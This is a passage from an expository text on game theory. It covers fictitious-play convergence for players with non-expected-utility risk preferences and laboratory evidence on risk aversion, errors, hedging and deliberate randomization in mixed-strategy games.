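| **Bottom** | 5, 1 | 1, 0 |

Bottom is worth its mean, 1 + 4q, at every q. Top is worth its mean, 10q, until q reaches 1/5. Its value then stays at 2 until q reaches 1/2, because the worse half of cases has a payoff of 0. Top's value is 20q − 8 between 1/2 and 4/5, and equals the mean again from 4/5 onward. Row therefore prefers Bottom when q is below 1/6, Top between 1/6 and 1/4, Bottom between 1/4 and 9/16, and Top above 9/16.

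Column is indifferent when Row plays Top with probability one half, and the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. It therefore has three equilibria, and Row plays Top with probability one half in each.

| Probability of Left | Value to Row | Fictitious play nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1.67 | Spirals inward |
| 1/4 | 2.00 | Usually moves away |
| 9/16 | 3.25 | Spirals inward |

If Row were risk-neutral, only the first equilibrium would exist. When Column plays Left slightly more than 1/6 of the time, Row plays Top more often, which leads Column to switch back to Right. When Column plays Left slightly more than 1/4 of the time, Row plays Bottom more often, so Column plays Left even more.

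Past play determines which equilibrium the players reach. In continuous-time fictitious play, the frequencies of past actions move steadily toward the current best replies. If Row has played Top half of the time, the frequency of Left converges to 1/6 when Column has played Left 20 percent of the time, and to 9/16 when Column has played it 30 percent of the time. Row values the game almost twice as highly at the second equilibrium.

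Liang and colleagues prove that fictitious play converges in every two-by-two game in which each advantage function has finitely many zeros, all strictly between q = 0 and q = 1, and changes sign at each. The two players' frequencies can be plotted as a point in a square. Lines at the switching values divide the square into rectangles, and within each rectangle the point moves straight toward one corner. This motion shrinks areas everywhere, so the point can't circle a region and return to where it began. It must approach a corner or a crossing of two switching lines, and the limit is an equilibrium. In the round-by-round version, the point can overshoot a line, but the overshoot shrinks to zero as the history grows.

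### A cycle when one player has three actions

Convergence can fail once one player has a third action. Liang and colleagues, with help from the AI model GPT-6.0 Astra, constructed a counterexample in which Row evaluates outcomes by averaging the worst fifth of cases and Column is risk-neutral.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 | −3, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 0 | −1, −2 | 2, −7 |

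Column prefers C1 when the frequency of Top is below 2/3, C2 when it is between 2/3 and 5/7, and C3 when it is above 5/7. If Top's frequency starts at 2/3 and Column has played the three actions with frequencies of about 0.67, 0.26 and 0.08, Column then plays C1 for a while. As C1 becomes more frequent, Row switches from Bottom to Top, back to Bottom, and to Top again. A risk-neutral Row would switch at most once, but this Row switches three times because the worst fifth of cases contains a different mix of Column's actions for Top than for Bottom. C3 is the worst outcome for Top and C2 is the worst for Bottom, and C1 enters the worst fifth only once it is frequent enough.

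Row's last switch raises the frequency of Top until Column moves to C2 and then C3. Row then returns to Bottom, Column goes back to C2, and all frequencies return to their starting values. In the continuous-time version, this cycle repeats forever. Each cycle quadruples the total number of rounds represented, so it lasts three times as long as all the play before it. Liang and colleagues don't establish whether the round-by-round version also cycles.

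The game has an equilibrium in which Row plays Top with probability 5/7, and Column plays C2 with probability 14/15 and C3 with probability 1/15. Fictitious play on this cycle never comes near it, because the frequency of C1, which has probability zero in this equilibrium, never falls below 2/3.

Both versions of fictitious play converge again if two main conditions hold, along with some restrictions on ties. First, as the frequency of Top changes, Column's best reply must change only finitely often, with exactly two actions tied at each change. Column can satisfy this condition with a nonlinear functional, such as conditional value-at-risk or mean minus variance. Second, Row's best reply must depend on Column's frequencies only through a single weighted sum, and it must switch at only finitely many values of that sum.

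The second condition is much more restrictive. Expected utility satisfies it because the advantage of Top is then the sum of Column's frequencies, each multiplied by the difference in utility between Row's two actions. K_a satisfies it too, since it ranks lotteries as an expected utility does. Conditional value-at-risk violates it in the counterexample, where Row's preference changes three times along a straight line of frequencies even though Column is risk-neutral.

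## What laboratory games show about players' risk attitudes

In experiments on mixed equilibria, people often play differently from what theory predicts for risk-neutral players. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (2002, published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2003), Goeree, Holt and Palfrey designed a game, with payoffs in cents, to separate risk aversion from mistakes.

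| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Down** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Up and Left are safe, since they pay either 160 or 200. Down and Right pay either 10 or 370. In six sessions, 68 students played the game for ten rounds, always in the same role but against randomly chosen opponents.

| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, risk-neutral | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Observed | 0.47 | 0.65 |
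| Nash, utility x^0.56 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Utility x^0.56 with logit errors | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Mistakes alone can't produce these frequencies, because Column chose Left more often than Right in all six sessions. If Column plays Left more than half of the time, Down pays Row more than Up on average, so a risk-neutral Row who chooses better actions more often plays Down more than half of the time. Right is then better for Column on average, so a risk-neutral Column who also chooses better actions more often would play Left less than half of the time, which is a contradiction. Left therefore can't be the more common choice in any quantal response equilibrium between risk-neutral players, logit or otherwise.

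Risk aversion can explain why Column favors Left. Goeree and colleagues assumed the utility function x^(1−r) and estimated r at 0.44, with a standard error of 0.07. If players with this utility function made no mistakes, Row would choose Up as often as Column chose Right, because both face the same gambles. Mistakes are therefore needed to explain why Up was more common than Right.

Kindness, meaning that players put some weight on the opponent's earnings, is a less likely explanation. If both players are risk-neutral and equally kind, and make logit errors, no combination of kindness and noise reproduces the two observed frequencies. This doesn't rule out more complicated social motives, such as a dislike of earning less than the opponent.

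The close fit in the last row of the table is weak evidence for the model, because the model has two parameters and the game provides only two frequencies. A better check comes from ten choices the same subjects made outside the game, each between a lottery paying 200 or 160 and a lottery paying 370 or 10. In each choice, both lotteries had the same stated probability of the higher prize, so known odds in effect replaced the opponent. These choices gave an r of 0.31, with a standard error of 0.03. The gap between this estimate and the one from the game is less than twice its standard error, if we treat the two estimates as independent.

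### Why this is not evidence against expected utility

The fitted player maximizes expected utility but makes errors. This model is equivalent to ordinary logit equilibrium with every payoff x replaced by x^0.56, so the estimates neither show nor rule out a violation of the independence axiom.

Goeree and colleagues also analyzed four games by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber. In game A, Row gets 90 cents if the players choose Up and Left, 10 cents if they choose Down and Right, and nothing otherwise. Column gets 10 cents whenever Row gets nothing. Game B multiplies Column's payoffs by four, game C multiplies both players' payoffs by four, and game D lowers Row's 90 cents to 40. The table gives the frequencies of Up and Left, along with the fits that Beggs (2021) calculated for two models in *Games with Second-Order Expected Utility*.

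| Game | Nash, risk-neutral | Observed | Curved utility and logit errors | Hedging, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.64, 0.24 | 0.65, 0.26 | 0.61, 0.25 |
| B | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.63, 0.24 | 0.57, 0.24 | 0.61, 0.25 |
| C | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.59, 0.26 | 0.58, 0.23 | 0.61, 0.25 |
| D | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.33 | 0.59, 0.35 | 0.57, 0.33 |

The estimated r is 0.43, almost the same as before. Without errors, this much risk aversion would raise the frequency of Left in game A from 0.10 to 0.22, close to the observed 0.24. It would leave the frequency of Up at one half, because Column's payoffs take only two values. In the first model, therefore, only errors can explain why Row chooses Up more often when Up has a large prize.

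These four games can't separate utility from probability weighting, because every action in them pays either nothing or one positive amount. For similar games by Jack Ochs, Goeree and colleagues replaced curved utility with a weighting function, which fitted nearly as well. But the estimated function underweights small probabilities, whereas prospect theory assumes that people overweight them.

Ochs's data pose a more serious problem for expected utility. He paid subjects in lottery tickets, so a payoff of 9 gave them nine times the chance of winning a fixed prize that a payoff of 1 did. As in the win-or-lose games discussed earlier, anyone who satisfies reduction and prefers a better chance of the prize, including every expected-utility maximizer, should care only about the average number of tickets. Yet Goeree and colleagues estimated an r of 0.42 here too, and concluded that the tickets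 had not made subjects risk-neutral.

This estimate of r can't measure the curvature of utility for money. Subjects may have violated reduction, as Beggs suggests, or they may have treated tickets as money. The estimate also depends on the assumption that errors follow the logit rule.

### Errors or hedging

Beggs's own model, in which players make no errors, combines the aggregate evaluation from the previous section with a concave utility function, so mixing can hedge against the opponent's choice. Row is willing to mix even when Up is better on average, so a larger prize for Up can make Row play it more often.

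This model has one parameter and fits games A to D slightly better than curved utility with logit errors, which has two. In the game with safe and risky actions, it fits slightly worse, predicting 0.42 for Up and 0.63 for Left. We therefore can't tell from aggregate frequencies in these games whether Row is making errors or hedging.

Results from twelve games studied by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura suggest that errors explain play better than hedging does. In six of the games, the two players' payoffs add up to a constant, so the equilibrium mixture guarantees a player the same average payoff whichever action the opponent takes. A player who hedges therefore faces no remaining risk and should play the Nash equilibrium exactly. In the first game, that means choosing Left with probability 0.91, but players chose it only 69% of the time. Both logit models fit the twelve games better overall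 than the hedging model does, although all three models fail Beggs's tests for constant parameters.

The other six games test strategic invariance. Each is one of the constant-sum games with a bonus for both players that depends only on the opponent's action. Nash equilibrium and ordinary logit equilibrium predict no change in play, but Beggs rejects this prediction in four of the six pairs. In all four, Row played Top more often with the bonus. In the first pair, for example, the frequency of Top rose from 7.9 to 14.1 percent.

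A cautious Row would react this way, because the bonus narrows the gap between Top's two payoffs and widens the gap between Bottom's. But so would a Row who wants Column to earn more, since Column gets a bonus whenever Row plays Top. The comparison is therefore evidence against strategic invariance, but it doesn't show that risk attitudes are the reason.

### Constant noise and additive statistics

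McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber rejected a constant λ across their games. Goeree and colleagues replied that risk aversion could explain why multiplying payoffs by four had so little effect. With their estimate of r, quadrupling the money multiplies utility by only 2.2, and the equilibrium barely changes from game B to game C. Allowing for risk aversion helps, but Beggs still rejects a constant λ. His hedging model passes the corresponding test in these four games.

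The same data are hard to reconcile with the simplest monotone additive statistics. Min-Max-Mean players who share the same parameters can't produce the frequencies in game A. Every action in that game has a minimum payoff of 0, so the weight on the minimum doesn't affect how players compare actions. With payoffs in cents, Column's choices imply a weight of 0.40 on the mean. Given that weight, Row's choices imply a weight of −0.06 on the maximum, but the theory doesn't allow negative weights. We could avoid the negative weight by giving the players different parameters, but Row would then have to be about a tenth as sensitive to average payoffs as Column.

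A single K_a does better in game A, where it reproduces subjects' play with a = −0.029 and λ = 0.40. But in game C, the same parameters predict Up 51 percent of the time and Left 41 percent, while subjects chose Up 59 percent of the time and Left 26 percent. K_a makes players much more cautious when the stakes quadruple, but these subjects' play hardly changed. A weighted average of several K_a has more free parameters and might fit both games. Sandomirskiy and colleagues recommend Min-Max-Mean equilibria for empirical work but report neither estimates of them nor a laboratory trial of the card game.

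### Do people like to randomize?

Whether Row errs or mixes on purpose matters for the existence of equilibrium as well as for estimation, because a Nash equilibrium under whole-lottery evaluation may require players who are willing to mix. According to Crawford, an early design by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak could detect a taste for mixing but not an aversion to it. Coombs and Huang solved this problem by asking subjects to rank two lotteries and a mixture of them. The percentages in the first section imply that about 27 percent of all their observations fitted strict quasiconcavity, with the mixture ranked first, and 18 percent fitted strict quasiconvexity, with the mixture ranked last. But a nearly even split is weak evidence of either taste, because a subject who ranked the three at random would put the mixture first a third of the time and last a third of the time.

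Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, in *Stable Randomization*, published in 2023, asked 84 subjects to make each choice twenty times on one screen and paid for one answer drawn at random. A subject counted as mixing if she gave the same answer fewer than 18 times. The choices were of four kinds:

- a bet with a better chance of $25 rather than $5, against one with a worse chance
- a risky bet against a sure $15
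- matching pennies against past players, whose choices the experimenters announced
- games against other people in the room

Fifty-two percent of the subjects mixed in all four settings and 17 percent in none, so many mixed even when one bet dominated the other. Those who mixed chose the better bet 58 percent of the time when it won with probability 0.55, and 78 percent of the time when it won with probability 0.80. No monotone functional applied to the whole lottery can explain this mixing, even a quasiconcave one, because always choosing the better bet dominates every mixture. Beggs's kind of hedging can explain it, because a player with logarithmic utility chooses each option exactly as often as it wins if a correct prediction is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

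Several follow-up treatments tested other explanations. Mixing was just as common when a single draw settled all twenty answers, which counts against the idea that subjects mixed because they expected a winning number to be "due". It also didn't decline in an online version whose instructions hinted that the researchers didn't want people to mix. In another treatment, subjects answered one repetition at a time and learned immediately whether it was the one that counted. Mixing with a dominated bet then fell by more than 20 percentage points, to about 40 percent, and stayed there when the subjects returned to the original format. Mixing between the risky bet and the sure $15 didn't fall. So only some of the mixing was a mistake that people could unlearn.

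Subjects also mixed more in games than in equivalent individual decisions. In the matching-pennies game with announced odds of 80 percent, about half of those who mixed did not mix when the same odds came from a bingo cage. For the games against people in the room, Agranov and colleagues asked subjects for their beliefs about their opponents. They then gave each subject a weak signal about one opponent's choice and counted only those who mixed both before and after it. Someone who mixed because she was exactly indifferent should have stopped once her belief changed. Indifference therefore does not explain the mixing they counted, but beliefs that fluctuate from one answer to the next could.

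In Agranov and Ortoleva's *Ranges of Randomization*, subjects compared a fixed option with each alternative in a list and could randomize in each row. Most subjects randomized in most questions, over wide ranges of the alternative's value. Exact indifference can't explain this, since it should occur in at most one row.

The newest of these experiments suggests that people mix because their choices are noisy. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) let 900 people recruited online mix pairs of lotteries, then mix one of the original lotteries with the mixture they had made. Someone who chose the mixture because she liked it best should put all the weight on it. If the weights instead reflect noisy choices, someone who gave lottery A 70 percent of the weight should prefer A to her mixture, and so give A more than half of the weight again.

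Among participants who used a slider, about half of the answers in the first part were real mixtures. When they faced their own mixtures again, 14.8 percent of their answers fitted a strict taste for mixing and 75.7 percent fitted noisy choice. Random weights would have produced 18.2 and 59.6 percent, respectively. The 59.6 percent benchmark rises to 68.5 percent if the random weights in the first part follow the distribution that participants actually chose, so the 75.7 percent is weaker evidence for noise than it first appears.

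The slider displayed the payoff distribution that each mixture produced. Adeney therefore tests whether people prefer particular distributions of money, as whole-lottery evaluation assumes. A person who likes the act of spreading her choices might mix again in the second part, and the test could classify her as noisy. The two experiments are compatible if people often randomize on purpose but seldom because they prefer the resulting distribution.

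### Beliefs that look like caution

An experimenter who observes only actions can also mistake a belief for a risk attitude. In the game with safe and risky actions, suppose a risk-neutral Row thinks Column may simply choose the action with the highest possible payoff. Row then assigns a higher probability to Right, and if that probability exceeds 0.53, Row plays the safe Up.

Such beliefs seem to be common. Sandomirskiy and colleagues cite an experiment by Friedenberg and Kneeland (2024) in which 88 percent of subjects played as if their opponents, instead of behaving rationally, might follow a simple rule based on an action's highest payoff, its lowest payoff, or the sum of its payoffs. They also cite Avoyan and Schotter (2020), who found that players consider minimum and maximum payoffs when they face several games at once. Both findings make Min-Max-Mean equilibria more plausible, but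 neither shows that players value a lottery by its extremes. The first concerns what people expect others to do, and the second may concern which payoffs people notice.

Uncertainty about the opponent's probabilities can have the same effect. Suppose a risk-neutral Row thinks the chance of Right is between 0.21 and 0.53 and judges each action by its worst case. Both Up and Down pay less on average as Right becomes more likely, so Row evaluates both at 0.53 and is indifferent. A Row with r = 0.44 who is sure the chance is 0.37, the middle of that range, is also indifferent, so an observer who asked only for Row's best estimate could not distinguish between these two players.

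Choices with stated odds help separate risk attitudes from ambiguity because players know the probabilities. With the r of 0.31 estimated from the lottery choices, Row would be indifferent when Right has probability 0.42. Either ambiguity or sampling error could explain the remaining gap between 0.42 and 0.37.

Experiments by Evan Calford and others on ambiguity-averse players in games usually ask subjects for a single action, and the equilibrium concepts behind them assume that players don't mix. Calford (2016), in *Mixed Strategies in Games with Ambiguity Averse Agents*, points out that experimenters can't stop a subject from privately tossing a coin before she answers. He proves that, for a class of ambiguity-averse preferences, these coin tosses leave the equilibria unchanged, because subjects see their own draw as coming before the uncertainty about the opponent. The result does not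 extend to experiments in which subjects submit a mixture and the experimenter carries it out, because the subject's draw can then come last and serve as a hedge. The way an experimenter collects answers can therefore change the game.

### Rounds that players may combine

The estimates of r also assume that subjects treat each round separately. Suppose a player with r = 0.44 instead adds each payoff to the roughly 1,620 cents she expects from the other nine rounds. She is then indifferent when Right has probability 0.52 rather than 0.37, which makes her behave almost like a risk-neutral player. An observer who wrongly assumed that she considered each round alone would greatly underestimate r.

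Bland's experiment with two simultaneous Volunteer's Dilemmas suggests that people differ in whether they treat the games separately or jointly. In *Application: A Quantal Response Equilibrium with Discrete Types*, he estimates models in which everybody treats them separately, everybody treats them jointly, or the population contains both types. According to Sandomirskiy and colleagues, most of his subjects treated the games separately even though this cost them money. All of his models give every subject the same r, which measures caution, and the same λ, which governs how often subjects make mistakes, so the models can separate the two types only if subjects don't differ in either.
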